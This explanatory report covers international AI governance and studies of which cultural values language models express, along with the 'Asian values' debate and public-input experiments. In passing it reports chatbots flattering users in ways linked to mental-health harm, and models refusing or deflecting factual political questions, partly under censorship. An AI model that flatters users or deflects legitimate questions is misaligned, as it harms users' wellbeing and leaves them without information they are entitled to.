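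Neither resolution is binding, and both leave out military AI. Each country endorsed the other's resolution without changing its own policies that the resolution was aimed at. The United States tightened its chip controls again that December, and the Chinese government kept its limits on political speech.

A dispute over sovereignty reached a vote in September 2024, when the UN General Assembly was about to adopt the Pact for the Future along with the Global Digital Compact, which promised a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI. Russia proposed a last-minute amendment stating that the UN should not intervene in countries' domestic affairs, and the Assembly voted 143 to 7 not to consider it. Most members did not want to reopen a finished text. They were not rejecting the principle of non-intervention, which is already in the UN Charter.

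### Four summits

A separate series of AI summits has produced a declaration at each meeting. China and the United States both signed the first and most recent declarations, but each declined to sign one in between.

| Summit | Signatories | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | 27 countries and the EU | Signed | Did not sign |
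| Paris, February 2025 | More than 60 countries | Did not sign | Signed |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | About 90 countries and international organisations | Signed | Signed |

The Bletchley declaration warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but it did not commit any government to test them. At the Seoul summit, the firmest promises came from 16 companies, one of them Chinese. They said they would publish safety frameworks and would not develop or release a model whose risks they could not keep below a set limit.

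The Paris statement was mostly about inclusive and sustainable AI. Britain and the United States both refused to sign it, for nearly opposite reasons. Britain said it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security, while Vance had warned in Paris against too much regulation. Kratsios later described Vance's speech as an attempt to shift the conversation "from safety to opportunity".

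The New Delhi summit went further in that direction, with a theme of "people, planet, and progress", according to Digital Watch's *Leaders' Plenary* (2026). On its last day, Kratsios repeated that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI, AFP reported in *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). His government could still endorse the declaration without contradicting itself, because the text is voluntary.

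About three times as many governments and organisations endorsed the New Delhi text as the Bletchley one. This is probably partly because the later texts dropped the subject of dangerous models, but Britain had also invited far fewer countries than India did.

### The scientific panel and the vote on its members

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by consensus in August 2025. The panel has 40 members, with no more than two from any country, and covers only civilian AI. Its reports must be relevant to policy but "non-prescriptive", so the panel can describe the effects of a rule but not recommend one.

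The consensus ended in February 2026, when the Assembly voted on the panel's members. It approved them by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. China and America's European allies voted in favour. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

The panel wrote its first report in three months. According to Tanner and colleagues, its co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies because doing so would politicise the evidence. That reason is sensible, but even a purely scientific panel has to decide what counts as a harm. The report links chatbots' habit of flattering users to severe mental health problems, which almost any government would consider a harm. The panel could also measure how often models refuse to write political leaflets, but it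 could not call those refusals a harm or a safeguard without taking a side.

### The first Global Dialogue

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance met for the first time in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations came from 163 countries according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, or nearly 170 according to EJIL: Talk!. The meeting could not bind any of them, and it produced only a summary by the co-chairs, El Salvador and Estonia. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* points out that the summary carries less political weight because governments did not negotiate it. The statements governments read out are therefore better evidence of what they want than the summary is.

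Speaking for the Group of 77 and China, Uruguay called AI "first and foremost, a development issue" (Group of 77, 2026). It asked for permanent help with building capacity, voluntary financing, technology transfer and "full respect for national sovereignty". It also described transparency, human oversight and safeguards against discrimination as essential. The statement does not mention human rights, dignity or freedom. Its closest reference is to respect for international law, which includes human rights treaties for the states that have joined them.

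The EU described its approach as "grounded in international human rights law", and its *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) puts individuals and "their dignity, rights, freedoms and well-being" at the centre of AI development. Australia and Uruguay, in their own statements, also based their approaches on human rights law. EJIL: Talk! concludes that jurisdictions disagree on whether a global approach based on human rights is needed.

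Countries differ on whether to mention human rights in their statements, but they don't divide neatly into rich and poor. Uruguay read out the Group of 77's statement and then included human rights in its own. Japan left them out of its statement, although it has signed the Council of Europe's treaty on AI and human rights.

The United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, an automatic transcript, records 27 speakers at the government session on the second afternoon. Seven used the phrase "human rights". Three of them spoke for the EU, Ireland and the Netherlands, and four for India, Indonesia, Mozambique and Somalia, which are all members of the Group of 77. The phrase was not used by the British speaker or by the American, who talked about liberty and preventing censorship.

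The omission from the joint statement therefore probably reflects the difficulty of getting more than 130 governments to agree on a text, more than any shared indifference to rights. A phrase in a short speech is also weak evidence. Indonesia's minister, for example, said human rights must remain at the heart of AI governance, and ended by calling for "capacity before compliance".

Access to AI was the common theme. Tanner and colleagues report that in the consultations before the meeting, only governments ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Uganda's minister said Africa had less than 1% of the world's computing power for AI. Malawi's minister said countries like his had to accept unacceptable risks or be left behind. Pakistan and Zimbabwe supported a global fund for AI, but none of the rich countries that spoke that afternoon pledged money to it.

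But "access", like "fairness", can mean different things. The American speaker hoped to spread the "full AI stack" to partner countries, as the American AI Exports Program is meant to do. China's ambassador tied access to digital sovereignty, the freedom to choose a supplier, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Ambassador Jia Guide Delivers Remarks on “Bridging AI Divides”* (2026). The Group of 77 wants the ability to develop AI, govern it and adapt it to national conditions, which a country could still lack after buying every AI product that the United States and China sell.

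Even so, access may be the theme most likely to lead to real commitments, as EJIL: Talk! argues. A government can pay for data centres or train engineers in another country without first settling a moral dispute with it.

Many speakers also favoured "interoperability", meaning national rules that work together. The Dutch minister said this required a shared foundation that includes human rights law, but not a single rulebook. Indonesia's minister wanted "interoperability, not uniformity", because countries differ in their circumstances and level of development. Both could sign a statement supporting interoperability, yet they might disagree once a Dutch regulator had to decide whether to accept an Indonesian safety certificate for a system that monitors political posts. Bahrain's minister mentioned exploratory work on a global AI treaty and Mali's asked for clear international rules, but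 neither proposed any text.

The co-chairs' summary lists human rights among four areas of "emerging convergence", along with AI's promise, unequal capacity and the need for cooperation. *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a page by the UN's office for digital technologies (ODET), reports the summary's conclusion that respecting and protecting human rights "must be considered" throughout an AI system's life. Even Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, listed safeguarding human rights among the points participants stressed, in *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). But a government can consider human rights and then override them, so the summary's wording is much weaker than the EU's. Because governments did not have to approve the summary, it does not commit the Group of 77 to anything. The General Assembly has so far authorised no sessions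 beyond the second, in New York in May 2027.

### What China and the United States agreed about human control

The United States and China, which have the most powerful AI companies, have also held talks. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. The commitment is narrow and fairly clear, but neither side can inspect the other's systems to check it.

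The official talks then lapsed until Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, when the two governments agreed to restart them, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the aim was to keep advanced models away from non-state actors. That subject is promising because governments can agree to keep hacking tools from criminals even if they disagree completely about political leaflets. But Bessent also said the United States would put "U.S. values" on AI models and "roll those out to the world", which China is unlikely to have accepted.

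After another summit in September, the American government announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents, Axios reported. When a journalist asked whether bilateral talks meant that China had moved towards the American model, the Chinese foreign ministry's spokesperson replied that the UN should still be the main channel, but that the talks with Washington were also an important pathway, according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026).

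Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but did not describe any. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front*, the Chinese account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

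The Chinese phrase is in writing, but it covers all AI without explaining what control requires. It also closely follows China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023, so it is weak evidence that either side changed its position. Bessent's version is more specific about where it applies, but only an American official has described it, so China could deny having agreed to it.

A person can also be involved in a decision without controlling it. Suppose an AI system proposes targets and an officer has 30 seconds to approve or reject each one, seeing only a map and a confidence score. The officer is involved in every decision, but has no time to find out whether a building marked as a depot is a school. A government that promised human involvement could use this system without breaking its promise, but one that promised human control arguably could not. To agree on a rule, the two governments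 would have to specify how much time and information the officer must have.

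## Whose values AI models express

Governments have agreed on few binding rules for AI, but a chatbot sold worldwide already applies some norms. If a woman in Lagos and a woman in Berlin both ask it whether to leave an unhappy marriage, its answers will reflect some view of what spouses owe each other. That view comes from the text the model learned from, the people who rated its answers during training, and the developer's instructions, rather than from any treaty or parliament. Researchers try to work out whose view it is by comparing models' answers with those of people in different countries.

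### Models on a map of countries

The standard method is to ask a model the ten survey questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map and see which countries it is closest to on the map. The map places countries by their people's average answers to these questions, which include how important God is in their lives, whether abortion is justifiable, and whether greater respect for authority would be a good thing. One axis runs from survival values, which emphasize economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as tolerance of minorities. The other runs from traditional to secular values.

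In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) compared the survey answers of five OpenAI models, the last of them added in 2024, with those of people in 107 countries and territories. They told each model to answer as "an average human being". The models' answers were closest to those from English-speaking and Protestant European countries. On the study's map of cultural values, GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan. These models are now old, and Tao and colleagues warned that survey answers may not predict how a model behaves in ordinary conversation.

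A model's answers also may not resemble those of any country. Vida, Damken and Lauscher (2024), in *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences*, gave several models 6,500 car-crash dilemmas from the Moral Machine in ten languages. The same model often made different choices in different languages. Llama 3 tended to save the smaller group, whereas human participants in every ranked country leaned towards saving the larger one.

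### Advice on ten dilemmas

People ask chatbots for advice more often than they ask them to fill in surveys, so for *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* Jeripity Venkata (2026) wrote ten personal dilemmas. In one, an eldest child has a job offer abroad while their parents need care at home. In another, a family is already planning the user's wedding to someone the user feels nothing for. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave 840 answers to users from ten countries, in seven languages. Two other models scored each answer from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist), and Jeripity Venkata compared the scores with national results from the World Values Survey.

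On average, the models' advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the survey results. The gap was largest for Nigeria, at 1.85 points. Japan was the only country where the advice was more collectivist than the survey results, by 0.43 points. Jeripity Venkata concludes that the models rely on an outdated stereotype of a group-minded Japan.

The scoring is one reason for caution. No human rated the answers, and the two scoring models agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.575. These models may also share the bias they were supposed to detect, and because their instructions named the user's country, their own stereotypes could have affected the scores.

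More seriously, most of the survey questions used in the comparison appear to be mislabelled. Jeripity Venkata compares each dilemma with a single question. The study uses question 71 to measure attitudes to authority, but according to IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2023), a catalogue of the survey's questions, it asks about confidence in the government. The "gender" question asks about confidence in universities, the "divorce" question about greater respect for authority, and the "obedience" question about whether men make better business executives. Only the question on religion matches its label.

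Judging by its numbers, the study appears to have used these questions. On question 71, China gets the most collectivist score possible and Mexico the most individualist. Those scores are plausible as a measure of confidence in the government, but they are weak evidence of whether Mexicans think a student should defy their parents.

The Japanese result depends heavily on this comparison. In four of the ten dilemmas, the study gives Japan a survey score of 5, the most individualist score possible, so the gap in those four could only be zero or negative. For the two about marriage, the score comes from a question about respect for authority. IHSN records that 80.6% of Japanese respondents called greater respect for authority a bad thing. The study's own formula turns the Japanese answers into a score of about 4.6, not 5, and disliking authority is not the same as accepting divorce. Jeripity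 Venkata shows that the reversal remains without the dilemmas about marriage and women's careers, but most of the other dilemmas also use mislabelled questions.

The scores for the advice itself, which do not depend on the survey, average about 4.2 for American users, 3.9 for Nigerians, 3.7 for Japanese and 3.0 for Indians. This is some evidence that the models lean towards individualism in most places and adjust their advice a good deal for Indians. It does not show how far the advice is from what people in those countries believe.

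### How much of the result is noise

A model may also give a different answer when someone rewords the question or simply asks it again. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, measured how much this matters for the ten questions behind the map. They tested 12 models, most of them small, and calculated a noise-to-signal ratio for each model on each question:

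NSR = (R + W) / M

R is how much the model's answers vary when researchers repeat the same prompt, and W is how much they vary across 30 wordings of the prompt. M is how much the 12 models' average answers differ from one another. All three are standard deviations. Suppose a model rates whether abortion is justifiable on a scale from 1 to 10. If R is 0.4, W is 1.1 and M is 1.0, the ratio (R + W) / M is (0.4 + 1.1) / 1.0 = 1.5. A ratio above 1 means the noise (R + W) is larger than the typical difference between models, so one answer cannot reliably show whether this model is more permissive than the others.

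The ratio was above 1 for 49 (42%) of the 117 model-question pairs that Nguyen and Ahmad could test, and the highest was 5.56. Changing the tone of the prompt from neutral to friendly or combative moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 map units, about the average distance between GPT-4o and a country in the earlier study, but barely moved another model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a different answer on homosexuality in 25 of 29 other wordings than it gave to the standard prompt.

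Refusals also kept Nguyen and Ahmad from placing two models on the map. One Llama model would not answer the questions on homosexuality and abortion, and AceGPT, a model built for Arabic speakers, would not answer the one on national pride.

*On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) found similar instability in older, small models. A Mistral model's average squared distance from American respondents was 0.022 when it reasoned before answering and the study averaged many of its answers, but 0.188 when the study took only its most likely response. For comparison, the distance between Germans and Iranians is 0.069. Depending on the researcher's settings, the same model could therefore look fairly similar to Americans or further from them than Iranians are from Germans.

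This criticism is limited because M measures differences between models, not between countries. If all 12 models gave similar answers, M would be small and the ratio high, even if every model was clearly far from Jordan. A high ratio therefore undermines claims that one model is more Finnish than another, but not necessarily the claim that models in general lean towards self-expression. Nguyen and Ahmad confirm that lean, since all ten models they could place landed in the self-expressive half of the map under the neutral prompt, including four built in China.

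The Chinese models' position counts against the idea that a model simply inherits the values of the country that built it. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, tested models from the United States, Poland and China, and also found that none was closest to people from its home country (or, for the Polish model, neighbouring Slovakia). The Chinese model, Qwen3-4B, matched Chinese respondents worst of all. But they used only one survey question, on the importance of God. Nguyen and Ahmad asked all their questions in English, so a Chinese model might answer differently in Chinese.

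### Chinese and Western models on politics

A model's country of origin matters much more on politics. Pan and Xu found that Chinese models refused to answer questions about Chinese politics more often than other models did, and that their answers were shorter and less accurate. The developer's location made more difference than whether the question was in Chinese or English.

Counting refusals misses part of the restriction, because a model can also deflect, for example by sending the user to official channels or hedging so heavily that the answer is useless. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026), Chinese models deflected in 23% of their political answers in Chinese, compared with 2% in English. A foreign regulator who tested such a model only in English could therefore miss much of the deflection that a user in Shenzhen experiences.

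A model's refusal to discuss politics can also reflect censorship rather than caution. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tests whether models go along with political influence campaigns, so a model that refused to discuss politics at all would seem to do well. To check for censorship, it used 50 factual claims critical of the Chinese government, such as that the military violently suppressed the Tiananmen protests of 1989. Ten of the 19 models treated these claims much like other political topics, but censorship explained part of the reluctance of models from two Chinese labs.

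But "Chinese" and "Western" are crude categories here too. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures and measured how favourable each description was. The results differed between Chinese, Russian, Arab and Western models, but also among American models, mainly over progressive values, and between Chinese models built for the domestic market and those built for users abroad.

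A Chinese model can therefore be fairly liberal about abortion and still refuse to discuss Tiananmen. Chinese content rules, which cover Tiananmen much more closely than abortion, explain this more easily than a single set of Chinese values that shapes all the model's answers.

### Telling a model where someone lives

Naming a country in the prompt is the simplest way to bring a model's answers closer to those of the country's people. When Tao and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer as someone born and living in a particular country, its average distance from the country's real position fell from 2.42 to 1.57. The distance fell from 4.10 to 0.36 for Jordan but rose from 0.20 to 2.43 for Finland, which GPT-4o had already matched almost perfectly. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) found that, for many countries, this also helped with models whose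 weights anyone can download.

How the prompt mentions a country greatly affects how closely a model's answers match those of people there. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) put 101 questions from the World Values Survey to four models in three ways. They told the model that the user was from a country, asked it to answer as if it were from there, or asked it to predict how someone from there would answer. The table shows how much closer each wording brought the model to the country's real answers, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible distance. A minus sign means the model moved further away.

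| Model | "I am from…" | "Answer as if you are from…" | "How would someone from… answer?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

GPT-5.4's initial distance was 0.343. Asking for a prediction reduced this by about a fifth, while saying "I am from…", which is much closer to what a real user might say, reduced it by only about 2%. GPT-5.4 evidently contains more information about local opinion than it uses when answering for itself, so more local data alone might not change its answers much.

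All four models captured national differences on religion well, but did worse on trust in institutions and on democracy. They improved most for countries far from the English-speaking norm, such as Jordan and India, and least for Britain, Canada and the United States.

Building or retraining a model for one region may not solve the problem. Wedgwood and colleagues found that Jais, an Arabic model, predicted the answers of Egyptians, Jordanians and Moroccans less well than the four general models did. Czolgowski and Iyasele retrained a Polish model to fit the groups it had matched worst, all of them American. Its errors for those groups fell, but the groups it then matched worst were all older Chinese people.

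### Should a model match local opinion?

It is not obvious that developers should close every gap, even if they could. Wedgwood and colleagues say that a good score on their test does not make a model morally correct, and that survey answers are not a social ideal.

In one of Jeripity Venkata's dilemmas, a woman who has been married for six months wants to keep the career she spent years building, but her husband and both families expect her to give it up. The models' advice was 1.85 points more individualist than the survey results, the largest gap of any dilemma. That figure means little, because the survey question was about universities. But if a better survey found the same gap, a developer who wanted to close it would have to make the model advise women more often to give up their jobs.

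National opinion also includes the views of people in her husband's position. Suppose 70% of men and 40% of women in her country think a wife should stop working if her husband asks. With equal numbers of men and women, that is 55% overall. A model that matched the majority would side with the husband against the woman who asked and most other women in the country. It could match women's opinion instead, but that would not help a woman who lives where most women agree with her husband. The problem is worse for minorities. If most people in a country think homosexuality is never justifiable, a model that matched them would tell a gay user that his relationship is wrong, and gay people are too few to change the majority view.

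The case for matching starts with the power of a few companies, whose models hundreds of millions of people consult. If those models all lean the same way, they could gradually weaken traditions that people value. Tao and colleagues worry about this because small effects on what individuals write and believe can add up. Individualist advice can also harm the person who follows it. For example, a woman who leaves her husband in a country with little public support may lose her home and her income.

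These are good reasons for a model to know local facts, but they do not require it to adopt local opinions. It could tell the woman what the law says about property and divorce, how families like hers usually react, and which relatives might speak to her husband. It could then help her carry out her decision. This is still a fairly liberal answer, because it leaves the decision to her, and some Confucians would say it gives her family too little weight. Metz's version of Ubuntu, which also rules out forcing her, is closer to this answer.

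Matching local custom seems harmless, and often helpful, for questions such as how to address a mother-in-law or what to bring to a funeral. It is much harder to defend when it would deny someone a right that she could claim against the majority. For the many questions in between, such as how much of a salary to send to one's parents, a model could explain what people locally expect and what the alternatives are.

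It also matters whether the user asks for the local view. A user who wants advice from within her own religion can say so, and a model that gives it is doing what she asked. If the model instead guesses her values from her language, it may give her advice she didn't ask for. In Jeripity Venkata's tests, Claude's advice was more collectivist when a user wrote in the local language instead of English, and Gemini's was less so, but the differences were only about 0.14 points. If they were larger, two sisters could get different advice about the same family because one wrote in Hindi and the other in English.

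On political questions, a provider may not know what local people think. Chinese law can't show whether most residents of Shenzhen want a chatbot to refuse the leaflet, and neither can a survey that people are afraid to answer honestly.

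## Who may speak for a country or a culture

If neither the law nor a survey can show what people in Shenzhen want from a chatbot, it matters who claims to know. Governments, scholars and companies all make such claims. In the early 1990s, several Asian governments argued that "Asian values" made Western ideas of democracy and human rights a poor fit for their countries. Although that dispute was not about AI, it shows what can go wrong when someone speaks for a culture.

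### The "Asian values" debate

Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's prime minister from 1959 to 1990, told the journalist Fareed Zakaria in *Culture Is Destiny* (1994) that Americans should not "foist their system indiscriminately on societies in which it will not work". He said that East Asians see a person as part of a family and want an orderly society first, because nobody can enjoy freedom without it. Police in Singapore could make anyone who seemed to be on drugs take a urine test, and Lee said that in America that person would sue.

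Lee's claims were narrower than his reputation suggests. He told Zakaria that there was no "Asian model as such" and that he admired America's open arguments and accountable officials. He thought putting the group before the individual had helped East Asian economies catch up. But in Noema's *The Sage of Singapore*, he said that Confucian community spirit had decayed into nepotism and corruption on the Chinese mainland.

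Asian governments had taken a more cautious line in Bangkok in 1993, while preparing for a UN conference on human rights in Vienna. In Article 8 of the World Conference on Human Rights' *Final Declaration of the Regional Meeting for Asia* (1993), usually called the Bangkok Declaration, they accepted that human rights are universal but asked others to bear in mind "national and regional particularities" and differences of history, culture and religion. They also opposed making aid conditional on human rights. Yet in Article 7 they agreed that "no violation of human rights can be justified", which makes it hard to use culture as an excuse. Joseph Chan, who later defended rights as a fallback for Confucians, complained in Carnegie Council's *The Task for Asians* (1996) that Asian states kept moving between accepting universal rights and insisting on their own understanding of them.

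Some governments based their arguments more on poverty than on culture. In Vienna the Chinese delegate, Liu Huaqiu, argued that a country whose people lack food and clothing should put economic development first, according to HURIGHTS OSAKA's *Human Rights and the Asian Perspective* (1997).

Human rights groups from the region disagreed with the governments. They met in Bangkok from 25 to 28 March, ending the day before the governments' meeting began, according to Walsh's *Report on the Bangkok Preparatory Meetings*. Many feared that the governments would insist on an Asian version of human rights, according to HURIGHTS OSAKA's *Human Rights Declarations in Asia-Pacific*. In their own declaration, the groups denied that defending rights in another country infringes its sovereignty. Within a fortnight, two groups had spoken for Asia in the same city and contradicted each other, though voters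 had chosen only some of the governments and none of the activists. The 1998 Asian Human Rights Charter, excerpted in HURIGHTS OSAKA's *Our Common Humanity* (1998), later called theories of Asian values "a thin disguise" for authoritarianism.

### Sen's reply

The first well-known reply to Lee came from Kim Dae Jung, a South Korean opposition leader whom a military court had sentenced to death. In *Is Culture Destiny?*, Kim (1994) called Lee's view of Asian culture self-serving. He pointed out that the Confucian thinker Mencius had defended the people's right to overthrow a bad king almost two thousand years before John Locke did. He also doubted that Singapore left private life to families, since its government regulated even chewing gum. Kim expected democracy to flourish across Asia by about 2025, which was too optimistic. South Koreans elected him president in 1997 and Indonesia democratised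 soon after, but Myanmar's army seized power in 2021, and China and Vietnam are still one-party states.

In *Human Rights and Asian Values* (1997), the economist Amartya Sen argued that no set of values both united the people of Asia, then about 60% of the world's population, and distinguished them from everyone else.

Sen then broke the modern idea of liberty into two parts, that personal freedom matters and that it matters for everybody. Aristotle defended the first but excluded women and slaves, so the complete idea is recent in the West as well. It is therefore fair to look for the parts, rather than the complete idea, in older Asian thought, and Sen found many examples of them. In the third century BCE, the Indian emperor Ashoka used carved inscriptions to tell people to respect other sects, and he extended this tolerance to forest tribes. In the 1590s, while the Inquisition was active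 in Europe, the Mughal emperor Akbar decreed that people could follow whatever religion they pleased.

Defenders of Asian values cited Confucius most, but some of his teachings conflict with their position. He advised a student to tell a prince the truth even if it gave offence. When a governor praised a man for reporting his father's theft of a sheep, Confucius replied that an honest son would cover up for his father. Loyalty to family can therefore conflict with obedience to the state, though Lee's admirers tended to treat the two as inseparable.

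Sen did not claim that these men were liberals. Akbar, for example, wanted a young Hindu woman who had left home for a Muslim lover returned to her father by force. An emperor's decree is also weak evidence of what his subjects believed, let alone what their descendants believe now. The history refutes the claim that freedom is foreign to Asia, but it cannot show that most Asians today would rank freedom above order.

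Sen's best argument, which doesn't depend on the history, is that the people whose rights were in dispute were Asians. The West's hypocrisy, however bad, was no reason to deny them those rights. Sen also rejected the economic case for strong government. Botswana had grown very fast as a democracy, and studies comparing many countries had found no clear link between repression and growth. A government that silences its critics also loses their warnings. No independent democracy with a fairly free press had ever had a substantial famine, while famine in China killed 23 to 30 million people between 1958 and 1961.

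### What the defenders answered

Bilahari Kausikan, a Singaporean diplomat, helped to draft Article 8. In *An East Asian Approach to Human Rights*, Kausikan (1996) conceded that no culture excuses murder or torture, and described the paper as only one Asian point of view. But he thought that only a small core of rights was truly universal. Western countries also disagree about the rest. Britain, for example, had much stricter libel law than the United States. Kausikan argued that Singaporeans should choose their own policies because only they would suffer if a more liberal policy damaged Singapore, and that they could vote out a government whose choices they disliked.

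That is a serious argument, and most of it would apply to AI. Its weak point is its reliance on elections, as one of Kausikan's own examples shows. In 1994 Christopher Lingle, an American academic working in Singapore, wrote in a newspaper that some governments in the region used a "compliant judiciary" to bankrupt opposition politicians. He did not name a country, but the police questioned him and a Singapore court convicted him of contempt. Kausikan defended this as a way to preserve public faith in the courts. But if critics risk prosecution for saying that the opposition can't compete fairly, the government's victory at the next election is poor evidence that voters share its values.

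Twenty years later, Kausikan (2014) said in *1990s 'Asian values' advocate Bilahari explains the real reason* that geopolitics had been Singapore's main motive. The new Clinton administration seemed ready to build its whole relationship with China around human rights, which could have unsettled the region. Singapore joined the debate to give Washington a broader target than China while tempers cooled. The governments that met in Bangkok were split, roughly between Japan and South Korea on one side and China and Iran on the other, and Article 8 was the compromise. Kausikan still considers Article 8 a plain statement of fact, and a political motive doesn't make it false. But anyone who took the debate as a report of what Asians believed would have been badly misled.

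### Who claims to speak for a culture about AI

A claim about a culture's view of AI deserves more trust if people inside that culture can safely contradict it, and less if the speaker benefits from it. When the Chinese government presents limits on political leaflets as a national choice, contradicting it is risky for people in China, and the government benefits from the claim. Many residents of Shenzhen may approve of the limits, but the government's claim is not good evidence that they do.

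Democratic governments can fail to reflect their people's views too. Americans in the seven-country survey put safety ahead of innovation, while their government does not, but they can at least say so in public and vote for someone else.

Scholars usually have less to gain, but they often know a tradition's texts better than they know its people. A philosopher who shows that Xunzi might have allowed a son to install a camera against his mother's wishes has learned something about Xunzi, but not how many Chinese mothers would agree with him.

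Companies and research teams can also extrapolate widely from a few people's views. Mushkani describes a project in which 12 people rated how inclusive 20 streets were, at three points on each street. A model trained on their ratings then scored about 45,000 street images. A city that used the scores could say that residents had judged its streets, although only 12 residents had rated 60 places and the model had estimated the rest.

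### Governments, parliaments, experts, communities and lotteries

Only states can sign and enforce a treaty, so any binding global rule needs them, but they vary in how well they represent their people. Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed seven countries and, following ratings from the Swedish research project V-Dem, list China as a closed autocracy and India as an electoral autocracy. Nearly four fifths of the seven countries' people live in those two. The Indian government rejects the "electoral autocracy" label, with some reason, since voters took away the ruling party's majority in 2024.

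Elected parliaments have a better claim, because voters can remove their members. But few people vote on the basis of a candidate's views on chatbots, and a parliamentary majority can outvote the same minority indefinitely. The world also has no parliament. The closest thing to an international one, the European Parliament, gives Malta six seats and Germany 96, so relative to population, a Maltese vote counts roughly nine times as much as a German one.

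Experts can measure how often a fraud detector accuses honest people, but they cannot learn from their training whether a false accusation is worse than a missed fraud. The seven-country survey suggests that their opinions may also be unusual, since well-paid professionals in it were less concerned about safety.

The people a system affects often notice harms that others miss, as couriers did when an algorithm cut their delivery times. That is a good reason to give them a say in the system's design, as Mushkani proposes. But it is hard to decide who belongs to the group and who leads it. A union that speaks for couriers who want shorter hours may annoy those who want more deliveries.

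Random selection avoids self-appointed leaders. In a citizens' assembly, organisers draw members by lottery, adjust the draw so that the group resembles the population, and give members time to hear experts and debate before making recommendations. Members are not indebted to anyone for their seats, but voters cannot remove them.

A lottery also tends to leave out small groups. In a worldwide assembly of 100 people drawn in proportion to population, about 18 members would be Indian, 17 Chinese and four American. Māori, who number roughly one million, could expect a seat in one such assembly out of 82. For a rule about recordings of Māori speech, asking the community directly is clearly better than a lottery.

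### What companies and researchers have tried

In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, let members of the public write principles for a language model in an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 Americans, chosen to resemble the population in age, gender, income and region, wrote 1,127 statements on an online platform and cast 38,252 votes on one another's. The software sorted the participants into two groups by opinion, and the researchers kept statements that both groups supported. They edited these into a "constitution", a list of principles that a model uses to criticise and revise its own answers during training.

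About half of the public's principles overlapped with those Anthropic's staff had written. The public put more weight on balanced information and on access for people with disabilities. The researchers trained two small models, one on each constitution. The two did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, but the one trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories tested.

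This was good evidence that public input need not make a model worse, but much weaker evidence that the public had decided anything. The researchers left out a statement that AI should put the needs of marginalised communities first because it divided the two groups, and decisions matter most in disputes like that. Anthropic also kept control of its products. It later added a principle on disability rights from the experiment to the constitution of its Claude 3 models, but it did not have to. All the participants were American, although people use the company's models in most of the world.

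The Collective Intelligence Project has since extended its work to other countries with its Global Dialogues, in which about 1,000 people from some 70 countries answer questions about AI and vote on each other's written answers. Participants trusted AI chatbots more than the companies that build them. The dialogues are useful for finding such patterns, but they can't show what a country thinks. An even split would give about 14 people per country, for a margin of error of about 26 percentage points even if the sample were random, and people who join online surveys are not a random sample.

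Meta tried something closer to a citizens' assembly in 2023. With researchers at Stanford University, it brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, who read briefing material, discussed it in small groups and questioned experts. Most accepted chatbots that behave like humans or remember past conversations, as long as users are told. This level of agreement is encouraging, but Meta had a commercial interest in the outcome and helped choose the subject.

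The main precedent for a worldwide assembly is the 2021 Global Assembly on climate change. It chose 100 people by lottery, roughly in proportion to where the world's population lives. They met online for several weeks and presented a declaration at the UN climate summit in Glasgow. Governments had no duty to reply. They would need at least that duty for members of an assembly on AI to have more influence than survey respondents.

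### Counting the same answers three ways

Even if we knew exactly what people want, someone would have to combine their preferences. Suppose the seven countries in Lundgren and Tallberg's survey voted on whether AI rules should be national or international, each casting its whole vote for the option its respondents preferred. Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom would vote for international rules and China for national ones. The United States would abstain because its respondents had no clear preference.

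The populations below are 2025 estimates. The shares of computing power come from the UN scientific panel and leave about 10% for all countries other than the United States and China.

| Method of counting | International | National | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per country | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| By population | 52% | 39% | 9% |
| By computing power | At most 10% | 15% | 75% |

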